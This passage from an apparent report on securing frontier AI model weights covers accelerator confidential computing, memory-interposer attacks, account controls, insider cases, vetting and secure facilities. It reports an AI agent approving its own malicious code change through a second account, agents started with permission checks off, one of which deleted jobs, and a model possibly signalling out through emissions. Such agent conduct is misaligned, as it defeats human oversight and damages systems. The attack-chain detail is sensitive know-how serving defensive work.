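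Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends protection from eight accelerators to a full rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links across 72 accelerators and 36 processors. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same speed as without encryption. A cluster the size of Meta's would still need more than 1,100 of these racks, so securing the network between them remains the harder problem. An Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered a way to extend protection across several machines.

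### Where current accelerators fall short of SL5

The SL5 draft asks for an accelerator that can protect a model even if an attacker controls the host or physically attacks the hardware. Blackwell meets only part of this:

| SL5 requirement | Blackwell, according to Nvidia's documents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity, firmware checks, attestation | All present | Independent testing by the buyer |
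| Encrypted links between accelerators | Up to eight accelerators | Protection across a whole cluster |
| Accelerator controls who can read its memory | Needs a protected Intel or AMD processor | Independence from that processor |
| Signature checks on all code the accelerator runs | The accelerator checks its own firmware | The same control over other programs |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Covers "basic" physical attacks | Protection from sophisticated ones |

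Reliance on the processor is the most serious of these gaps. The confidential virtual machine holds the keys for talking to the accelerator, so someone who breaks into it may not need to attack the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to block the host's access before it decrypts anything, and to restore access only after encrypting the results.

The SL5 draft also says that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The Nvidia document it cites excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, and lists protection against devices that spy on memory or on the link to the accelerator among Nvidia's goals. However, events two months after the Nvidia document was published suggest that it is safer to plan as if all physical attacks were excluded, as the SL5 draft says.

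Even if the accelerator accepted only signed code, a compromised host might run several approved operations in an order that leaks data, although each is harmless by itself. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. One defence is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations run in an approved order. Thiergart and colleagues cite a research design that does this and also removes the owner's need to trust the processor. The other defence is to combine many operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. A developer can do this without the chip maker's help, but researchers who change their code every day would find it hard to work this way.

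In Rubin racks, Nvidia supplies the processor as well as the accelerator. Nvidia says this processor, Vera, supports confidential computing for single processors and whole racks. The owner then has to trust one chip company instead of two, but a flaw in that company's design could affect both the processor and the accelerator. Extending confidential computing to a whole rack doesn't by itself give the accelerator the independence that the SL5 draft calls for.

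### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on protected processors. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. The first two worked only on older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which the latest protected processors use.

CyberInsider reports that the TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, built its attack equipment for under $1,000, partly from second-hand components. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. The attack takes about three minutes.

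Intel and AMD encrypt memory so that the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can exploit this to recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Nvidia's encryption for data travelling to the accelerator avoids this weakness by changing with every message.

Researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines in trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). These keys also undermine Nvidia's protection, even if no Nvidia chip is broken, because it relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine to verify the accelerator. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one. The key server would then accept the machine's attestation report and release the key to the weights.

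SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media says neither plans to issue mitigations. Their memory encryption is built into the processors, so a thorough fix would probably need new hardware. It's unclear whether the attack works on Vera, since that processor uses a different type of memory, LPDDR5X.

For a developer that owns its data center, TEE.fail is mainly a reason to control who can touch the servers. An attacker would have to get past the guards or recruit an insider, and also take over the operating system. Access to servers in transit or away for repair needs to be controlled too. The key server should accept only machines on the developer's list, so that a key stolen from a server elsewhere is useless. Confidential computing still helps against a remote intruder, who can't install an interposer.

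A developer that rents servers is in a weaker position, because the cloud company already has both kinds of access that the attack needs. Protecting customers from the company that runs the machines was one of confidential computing's main selling points. After TEE.fail, the technology still offers good protection against a rogue administrator working remotely, but much less against the cloud company or a government that can force it to open its racks. A tenant can negotiate for locked cages, inspections and its own guards, but its security then depends on the contract as much as on the chip. For the most valuable weights, a developer should itself control physical access to the servers.

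Other flaws needed no interposer. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a February 2025 case in which Google found that AMD used a weak hash function to check the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, so an attacker could load malicious microcode. It also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching patterns in encrypted data. RAND's experts expected side channels to leak keys rather than weights. TEE.fail fits that expectation, but HyperTheft is an exception.

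### What hardware specialists bring

People who have secured games consoles, smart cards or phones are used to attackers who have the device in their hands. Console makers, for example, sell their machines to people who might want to break into them. This experience makes console engineers well suited to judging the security of a rented server, where the hardware's owner may be the attacker.

Payment modules, the sealed devices that guard banks' encryption keys, can erase their secrets if someone opens them. The SL5 draft suggests the same response for accelerators. Smart-card testers measure power use, timing and radio signals to find out what information a chip leaks, and will understand why Nvidia restricts precise timers in confidential mode. Phone makers know how to put a unique key into every device without letting factory staff learn it. Firmware reviewers look for mistakes such as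 AMD's weak hash function.

Chip designers and testers can help developers check hardware before buying it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip specialist could design these tests without knowing much about neural networks.

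The scale will be less familiar. Suppose a tamper sensor erases an accelerator's keys by mistake once every ten years. That would be a good record for a payment module, but 83,000 accelerators would have about 23 false alarms a day, and each could interrupt a training run. Attestation can also fail on legitimate machines. A routine firmware update or replacement part changes what the machine reports, so an outdated list of approved values could lock a developer out of its own model. In a survey described by VentureBeat, 84% of organisations cited problems with validating attestation and 75% cited a skills gap.

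Heat limits how an AI accelerator can be shielded from physical probes. A smart card uses well under a watt, so its maker can seal it in resin. Nvidia set a limit of 1,100 watts per accelerator in its B300 tests. A shield around such a chip has to let the heat out and still allow technicians to replace failed parts quickly.

Specialists may also miss the control they had at their old employers. A console company can specify its own chip, whereas most AI developers buy accelerators from a few suppliers that keep their firmware secret. Smart cards and payment modules have established certification schemes, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that no standard criterion exists for building a TEE on an accelerator. A specialist may spend as much time negotiating with vendors as testing hardware.

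80,000 Hours lists hardware among the areas of AI security with the worst shortages of people. Someone joining a developer could start work immediately on its attestation rules, key server and acceptance tests. Changing the accelerator takes years, because new features have to be included before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. To meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, developers have to persuade chip makers to add the features while the accelerators for those years are still being designed.

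## Enterprise and financial security experience

Confidential computing hides weights from an intruder who controls the server, but someone who logs in as a researcher with permission to use them doesn't need to defeat that protection. Enterprise security teams work every day to prevent this kind of account misuse, and most of their methods apply unchanged at an AI developer. People from banks and payment firms also have long experience designing procedures to guard against theft by trusted colleagues. Some of their assumptions, especially about how much harm a loss does, are wrong for model weights.

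### The accounts and devices around the weights

Enterprise security teams decide who has an account, which devices can use it, what it can reach and for how long. They also collect logs, search them for suspicious activity and respond to what they find. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page document from the company, lists ten controls that protect its weights. Six of them concern who is asking for access and from what machine:

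- Staff log in with physical security keys.
- Only authorised devices can connect.
- Those devices run only approved programs.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Systems refuse privileged operations from unapproved network locations.
- A second person approves access to weights.

The other four controls are limits on outgoing data, restrictions on where cloud storage can be located, network segmentation and central monitoring. An experienced enterprise engineer has probably run most of the ten. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety and security goals, that it has to "get a large number of small things right". In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles.

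### From a stolen account to a stolen checkpoint

An attacker who wants to steal a model checkpoint might start with one researcher's login. A different control should stop each step of the attack, and each control has a common way of failing.

| The attacker's step | Control that should stop it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lures the researcher to a fake login page | A physical security key, which responds only to the real site's address | The help desk registers a new key for a caller who sounds like the researcher |
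| Puts malware on the laptop to copy a session that is already logged in | A list of approved programs | The malware runs inside an approved program, such as a code editor |
| Uses the copied session from another computer | Device checks and frequent logins | The attacker works through the researcher's own laptop |
| Looks for checkpoints and tries to open one | Least privilege, which gives the account no standing access to weights | An old project left a permission behind |
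| Requests temporary access | Approval by a second person | The approver recognises the name and agrees |
| Copies the checkpoint to an outside storage account | Rules on where data can be stored | Someone made an exception and forgot it |
| Sends it out over the network instead | An outbound limit and an alert on unusual traffic | Engineers based the limit on the wrong file size |
| Comes back after a password reset | Incident response that ends every session and removes any keys the attacker added | The team misses one |

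Approving temporary access depends most on human judgement, because a busy colleague has to notice that something is wrong with the request. The approver should call the researcher or walk over to their desk, since an attacker who controls the account can also answer messages sent to it.

Decoys can help at the fourth step. Anthropic uses honeypots, which are fake targets that legitimate users have no reason to touch. An alert on a fake checkpoint directory would give a clearer warning than an alert on bulk reads, because restarts also trigger the bulk-read alert.

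### Suppliers with accounts of their own

Outside workers rate and correct a model's answers to help train it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through platforms for this work, and that outside vendors had vetted them. No security team can know that many people, so it has to limit what a thief could do with each vendor's access. A vendor's key should give access only to the model its staff are working on, function only from the vendor's systems, and expire when the project ends.

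Misuse of a vendor's access can go unnoticed for some time. In April 2026, vendors' contractors obtained an API key, and models including Mythos Preview were reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of finding out, so most of the delay was in detection.

Anthropic also requires the partners whose systems run its models to have protections equivalent to its own, including multi-factor login, audit logs and measures against insider threats. Enterprise staff who have managed suppliers will know that a promise in a contract needs checking. They can ask a supplier for a list of everyone with administrator access and see whether it can explain why each person has it.

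### Exporting a checkpoint under a bank's rules

If a researcher wanted to send a model checkpoint to an outside organisation for testing, a bank would treat the transfer like a very large payment.

Separation of duties would prevent any one person from completing the export. The researcher makes the request, and the model's team confirms that the tester needs the weights. An infrastructure engineer sends the file but can't change the destination, because only the security team can edit the list of approved recipients. In a fast-growing company, one engineer may hold all these permissions, often because nobody removed the ones granted when the company was small.

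Two-person approval is the financial control that AI developers have discussed most openly. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier model security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared this to controls in financial technology under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate accounting, and said that even small AI companies could adopt it. Its 2025 account describes an automated version for model weights.

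How much a second approver helps depends on who chooses them. In Nevo's example, each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of being dishonest. If the system picks the approver at random, a dishonest researcher has a 2% chance of getting a dishonest colleague. If the researcher can choose, the chance that at least one of the other 49 would cooperate is 1 − 0.98⁴⁹, or about 63%. The 63% figure pessimistically assumes that the researcher can tell who would cooperate, but random assignment takes little effort and removes the problem.

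The two approvals must also come from two people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI agents with access to the live internet. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to approve the change, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A developer that gives accounts to both staff and agents should require a named person to make each approval with a physical key.

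Banks divide control of their most important cryptographic keys among several custodians, any three of five of whom might have to act together, for example. For the export, the developer could encrypt the checkpoint with a new key and send the file first. The custodians would release the key only after the recipient confirmed that the right file had reached the right machine. If something went wrong before then, they could destroy the key and make the 2 TB file unreadable, but destroying it would not protect the checkpoint after the recipient had decrypted it.

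Banks may record staff phone calls, run automated checks for unusual transactions, and require employees to take leave, during which a colleague takes over the work and may notice a hidden scheme. For the export, a monitoring team could record the engineer's session and compare the amount of data sent with the size of the approved file. Compulsory leave would also suit key custodians. Researchers may resent being watched more than traders do, because traders expect it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff about how stricter security would affect their work and using the answers to design the controls.

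An independent auditor would start with the network records, choose several large outgoing transfers and ask to see the approvals for each. An auditor who started with the approvals would find only exports that went through the proper process. Anthropic said outside auditors who reviewed its early designs suggested important improvements.

### An insider at Google

A commercial insider-risk programme combines technical logs with information from managers, human resources and investigators. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, describes how such a programme missed a theft of AI secrets. A jury later convicted Ding, but the details in the indictment are allegations.

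According to prosecutors, Google required two-factor login, identified every device on its corporate network and logged file transfers. Google used software to monitor for confidential data leaving the company, and only staff who needed the trade secrets could open them. Automated tools and analysts also compared badge records with login locations.

Ding worked on software for Google's AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to the files. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection. For part of that time he was in China, helping a startup raise money. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was on a trip to China, which made it look as if he was at work.

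Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company. Google then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

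The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The government is appealing the espionage ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret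 theft*.

Ding took designs for chips and data-centre software, which are much smaller than model weights. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. As plain text, that is roughly 6 megabytes, which would take under a minute to send under a 1 Mb/s outbound limit. It would also have been hard to require two-person approval for documents he needed for his job.

Google already had the records of Ding's older uploads when it first questioned him, but prosecutors say it found those uploads only after it learned of his company. A fraud investigator might have caught him three weeks earlier. Investigators who find one suspicious payment usually search for others before they accept an explanation, because a thief is unlikely to be caught the first time.

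Developers have published little about how they handle such people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's protections still don't cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Slow investigations also make limits on outbound data rates less effective. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* cites a 2026 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. At 1 Mb/s, an insider could copy out a 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model in 46 days.

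### Customers who hide who they are

Fraud analysts at banks look for people who open accounts under false names, take over other people's accounts or control many accounts. They link accounts through shared payment cards, phone numbers, devices and network addresses. At an AI developer, they can also compare the prompts that accounts send, since accounts that seem unrelated may send nearly identical prompts or divide up a list of questions.

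Limits on individual accounts won't stop a coordinated group. Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a serious attempt to copy a model's abilities, and 200 accounts could reach that total by collecting 50 each. The only evidence may be small clues spread across the accounts. These clues can also mislead, because a university's students may share a network address and a software company's customers may all send requests from the same template.

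The analysts also need records that go back far enough to compare requests over time. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several only by making such comparisons. It therefore plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even though it has agreed to store nothing for some customers. Bank analysts rarely have this problem because banks must keep transaction records.

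Banks warn each other about fraud rings, and AI developers have begun to share warnings too. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and says the company shared information with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its six member companies to share information, but it wants clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law allows them to share.

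Hidden networks are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 of a developer's million accounts belong to such networks. A detector that catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce 180 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones.

A bank can often resolve a false alarm by texting the cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. An AI developer can't do that when the suspect is the customer. Suspending the account might shut down a hospital's software, and investigating it might require staff to read private conversations. But if the developer misses a real case, it can't take back dangerous advice or a copied ability the way a bank can refund a stolen payment. Analysts therefore need intermediate steps, such as slowing an account down, asking for proof of identity or removing access to the riskiest capabilities while they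 investigate.

### Where the experience misleads

People from regulated industries may put too much trust in certificates. In May 2025, Anthropic had several, including SOC 2 Type 2, which tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and ISO 27001. From that month until April 2026, its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the human-feedback platforms. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have caught, so a reviewer looking for alerts would have seen none. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters don't protect model weights, but a control that does could also fail without raising an alert. A security team can check for such a failure by attempting something forbidden and seeing whether the system blocks it.

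*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes whether the company meets its own security policy, treating the policy as a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic's August 2026 document redacts the caveats to six of its ten model-weight controls and doesn't identify which six.

Controls designed for stable systems can also miss short-lived AI agents. A bank's payment system changes on a schedule, so reviewing permissions every three months may be enough. At Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has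 since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the bypass. A quarterly review would have missed these agents' accounts, which existed for only an afternoon. Permissions for agents have to take effect when the agent starts and expire when its task ends, and each needs a named person responsible for it.

The most serious mistake would be to measure model theft as a bank measures fraud. A bank can multiply the chance of a loss by its average cost and spend up to that amount on prevention. If a model cost $78 million to train and had a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the expected loss would be about $1.6 million a year, enough for only a small security team. But training cost is the wrong measure of the damage, because the developer still has its model after a theft and much of the harm may fall on people who were never its customers.

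A court order cannot repair the damage either. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but anyone who learned Google's designs will still know them. A stolen model also keeps working, because its developer cannot cancel it the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Bank staff who have planned for rare losses large enough to bankrupt the firm will be better prepared for this kind of loss than colleagues who managed a steady rate of card fraud.

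## Defence and intelligence experience

A foreign intelligence service may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a target it considers important, so it can't be deterred the way a bank deters many thieves, by making a theft cost more than it pays. People from defence and intelligence work have planned for such an opponent, which few commercial security teams have done. They know how its methods fit together, and how to organise staff and buildings so that one success doesn't give it access to everything. However, they have usually worked with government legal powers that a private company lacks.

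### How a state combines its methods

Companies often assign network security, hiring, building access and purchasing to separate departments. An intelligence service can exploit all four in one operation. To reach an isolated network that holds model weights, it might break into a cooling contractor's email to find out who services the data centre and when. It could then bribe or coerce one of the technicians to plug a small device into a server during a routine visit. A replacement part that the service tampered with in transit from the supplier could give the device a way to send data out.

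Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists all these methods as ways to attack AI systems. Each step can look minor to the department that notices it. The email break-in happened at another company, the technician had a valid pass, and the part came from an approved supplier. Counterintelligence staff are used to asking whether such events are connected.

They also know that human methods can require few resources. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five categories of attacker, including amateurs. An employee who says too much at a conference may give away a training technique to someone with no hacking skill.

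### Compartments

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. It doesn't entitle the holder to see all of them, because agencies divide sensitive work into compartments, each with its own list of people who need to know.

Compartments limit how much one person can betray. In Nevo's earlier example, 50 employees each have a 2% chance of being dishonest, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. If all 50 know a complete training method, any leak can expose all of it. If the company instead splits the method into five parts and gives each part to ten people, the chance of some leak is still about 64%. But the chance that any particular part leaks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the chance that all five leak is about 1 in 5,000.

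That calculation assumes nobody belongs to several groups and one part is of little use alone. Both assumptions may be wrong at a research company, where senior scientists move between projects and a single idea can be valuable. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle for protecting techniques, with stricter divisions at each of their five levels from the second up.

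### Five levels of staff

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues give every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The US government grades its own positions in a similar way, by the damage the holder could do. Each level adds to the obligations of the one below:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
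| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people with custody of weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86". The real SF-86 is the questionnaire that applicants for American security clearances fill in about their past, finances and foreign contacts. Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, as well as when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises a concern.

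The monitoring programme follows Executive Order 13587, which requires organisations that handle classified information to watch for insider threats. A team from information security, personnel security, human resources, legal and physical security shares information and can suspend someone's access.

Two-person rules apply to computers and rooms. Sensitive operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, and the company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the approvers. In the secure areas, two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone below SenL-5, including suppliers' technicians, needs a constant escort. In the cooling-contractor example, the escort might see the technician plug in the device.

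### Secure buildings and leaking signals

American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rules for these rooms to AI developers. Any system with a network path to protected information must be in a "Red Zone". Systems in a "Black Zone" have no such path, though they may be in the same building.

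| Requirement | What the SL5 draft asks for | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed rooms | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing, no windows unless safety codes require them | ICD 705 and ICS 705-1, from the Director of National Intelligence |
| Alarms | Sensors at every entrance and motion detectors inside, with a response in 5 minutes for material in the open or 15 for material in approved containers | ICD 705 |
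| Entrances | Two interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in | NIST SP 800-53 |
| Signal leakage | Radio shielding, filtered power, no wireless devices | TEMPEST/1-92, a government memorandum on leaking signals |
| Racks that hold weights | Shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels | NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification |
| Nearby cables | Hardened conduit with alarms | CNSSI 7003, from the Committee on National Security Systems |
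| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers | The NSA's "Rule of Two", with devices validated under the federal standard FIPS 140-3 |

These rules will need some adapting for a computing cluster. Office staff can lock papers in a safe at night, but a cluster has to keep running, so the five-minute response time would probably apply to most of a data centre. A cluster also needs far more power and cooling than an office, and every pipe or cable through the shielding could let signals leak out. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 may call for an updated ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centres. A developer worried only about theft of weights and keys could apply less of the directive than one also worried about sabotage or stolen techniques.

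TEMPEST is the government's name for side-channel leaks through stray radio signals and power use. Reducing a signal by 100 decibels cuts its power by a factor of ten billion.

The shielding mainly protects encryption keys, which are short enough to leak this way. At one bit a second, a 256-bit key would leak in under five minutes, but 2 TB of weights would take about 500,000 years. Thiergart and colleagues raise the newer concern that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to communicate with the outside. They have not settled whether racks need the full NSA specification or a weaker one.

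### What a private employer cannot copy

ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, argues that protecting advanced AI takes the same tools that protect classified programmes. The tools look similar, but a company has weaker powers to use them.

An AI company can't get security clearances for its staff just because their work is sensitive. According to RAND, an employee must need classified information for official duties, and a US government agency must sponsor them. The company also can't search intelligence files, so it might learn that an applicant has a business partner abroad but not that the partner works for an intelligence service.

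State employment law restricts what a company may do with the information it finds. Under a California law described in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see their own counterintelligence assessments.

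Criminal penalties differ too. Knowingly lying on the government's SF-86 is a crime, while someone who lies on a company's version may only lose the job. Disclosing classified information can itself be a crime, but for a company's secrets, prosecutors usually have to prove trade-secret theft or economic espionage. The Ding case showed how hard it can be to prove economic espionage.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They also ask how to screen foreign staff and overseas offices to an equivalent standard, and whether close monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. The June 2026 wording of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* control offers developers two options. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and judges the results. This would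 give the strongest assurance but might require new law. The other is the five-level system, which companies can run themselves. The task force still calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) took a step towards the first route by giving defence, energy and intelligence agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and help with vetting, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee any of these.

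Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings about an employee and send the company only a recommendation on access. That would avoid the conflict with California law. But an employee could then lose access without learning why, and mistakes would pose the greatest risk to people with foreign relatives.

### Nevo's state-backed programme

Nevo doesn't expect companies to reach SL5 alone. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind its rivals if it alone pays for strong security. He proposes a national programme of two to three years, led by the White House, to develop the tools and facilities for SL5 before anyone has to use them.

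Civilian and defence security agencies would develop screening for AI staff. Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for the legal exceptions this screening might need. Intelligence agencies would collect information on threats to AI developers and speed up clearances for key employees so they could receive it. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and real insider credentials. The developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

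Nevo recommends doing a feasibility study, then building small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch, and then building full-scale data centres. The government would own these and operate them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars.

Starting with small sites makes sense, because they would test the shielding and staff rules before anyone builds a huge cluster. The attack exercises would also give better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. But developers have reason to be careful about how much they share. The government offering help is also a customer, and under the White House memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

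### Security in a research company

International staff are the hardest part of the conflict. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and ended its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. If a rule like this were permanent, a developer could lose many of its best researchers.

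Under one American arms-export rule, certain employers screen foreign staff for regular travel, continuing contacts or business ties that suggest a risk, rather than excluding them for nationality alone. Just Security proposes basic checks for most employees, closer checks for those who query unreleased models or run tests on dangerous subjects, and the most rigorous checks for the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards. Chinese nationals might still have to stay out of some weapons-related tests, because US policy is to deny licences for sharing military technical data with them.

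Open discussion, remote work and rapid change are also difficult at this level of security. Compartments stop researchers from hearing about a colleague's failed experiment, so they may repeat the mistake. Nobody can log in to a Red Zone system from home, and a new idea may have to wait for code checks or an escort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the strongest protection for techniques may involve restricting researchers' travel and communication. They expect this to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights would.

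One response is to apply the strictest rules only within a small enclave. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or read them out over the phone, so researchers could talk fairly freely outside the enclave without giving the weights away. They could still reveal the model's architecture, however, since RAND (2024) notes that an engineer can leave with the architecture in their head.

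The SL5 draft currently applies its rules more widely than this reply suggests. Its limits on interactive coding apply only inside the enclaves, but the wider research network must also be in Red Zones, where anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort. A developer would have to give hundreds of researchers the highest level or escort them all day. The June wording of the screening control, however, mentions only unescorted access to the enclaves. If the task force changes the building rules to match, the small-enclave argument will be much stronger.

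The other reply is to prepare early but switch on the full restrictions only if a model becomes dangerous or valuable enough, and then to do so within the task force's six-month target. MATS, a research mentoring programme, says Thiergart's team is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

Staff are harder to prepare in advance than buildings and equipment. Suppose 500 people need vetting and each case takes an investigator a week. Twenty investigators could finish in about six months. If 15% of the staff failed or refused, the company would lose 75 people from its most important project just as it became urgent. Vetting people gradually as they take on sensitive roles would reveal the problem sooner. No developer has operated at SL5, so estimates of how much it would slow research are guesses.

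### What newcomers have to unlearn

In classified work, accreditation means a responsible authority has approved a facility against an official standard. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager gives the approval. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this provides. The Foundation for American Innovation also found that developers lack a proven, consistent way to assess security designed for their clusters. A newcomer should therefore ask when someone last tried to get into the facility or remove data from it, and what happened.

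People from defence and intelligence also have to work without the authority that classification gives to security rules. Researchers at an AI company can challenge a rule, ask managers for an exception or leave for a rival. Explaining the threat helps, but former intelligence staff may be unable to share classified examples with their new colleagues, so they need public cases or a demonstration on the company's own systems.

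People from defence and intelligence need to change only some of their procurement habits. If they wait two years for an approved product, the cluster it was meant for may no longer be in use. They can often add an access rule or a monitored room now and improve it later. Shielded buildings and chip security features do take years, so experience of planning them is valuable. A newcomer could start by separating the quick measures from the slow ones, and ask for the building specifications before the company signs its next data-centre contract.

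## Outside data, models and code

Every frontier model depends on other people's code, data and chips, and sometimes on other people's models. Vetting staff and shielding buildings does little to stop an attack hidden in one of these. Application-security engineers, who find and fix weaknesses in software, have spent years dealing with tampered code, and much of what they know also applies to model files. It helps less with training data, because nobody can tell from reading a document how it will affect a model.

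### How the two supply chains differ

In a software supply chain, programmers write source code, a build system turns it into a package, and users install the package along with the others it depends on. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, but a defender can, in principle, read the source, rebuild the package and check that the result matches.

A machine-learning supply chain includes all of that software, and Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* also covers datasets, models, the formats for saving them, training frameworks and evaluations. Training turns these inputs into a model that defenders can't check in the same way. Nobody can read a trillion weights to find out which documents shaped them, and repeating the training run would reproduce any poisoned data's effects.

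| Input | What an attacker can change | What existing checks catch | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code libraries | A package, or the system that publishes it | Known flaws, altered files, packages with look-alike names | New malicious code in a genuine project's release |
| Downloaded models | Code inside the file, or the weights | Known dangerous instructions, changes made after signing | Harmful behaviour already in the weights |
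| Training data | Web pages, purchased datasets, contractors' answers | Malware, damaged files, changes made after collection | Readable text that teaches the model a hidden behaviour |
| Hardware components | Chips or firmware, during design, manufacture or delivery | Counterfeits, unsigned firmware, signs of opening | A backdoor built into a genuine chip |

### A malicious release of LiteLLM

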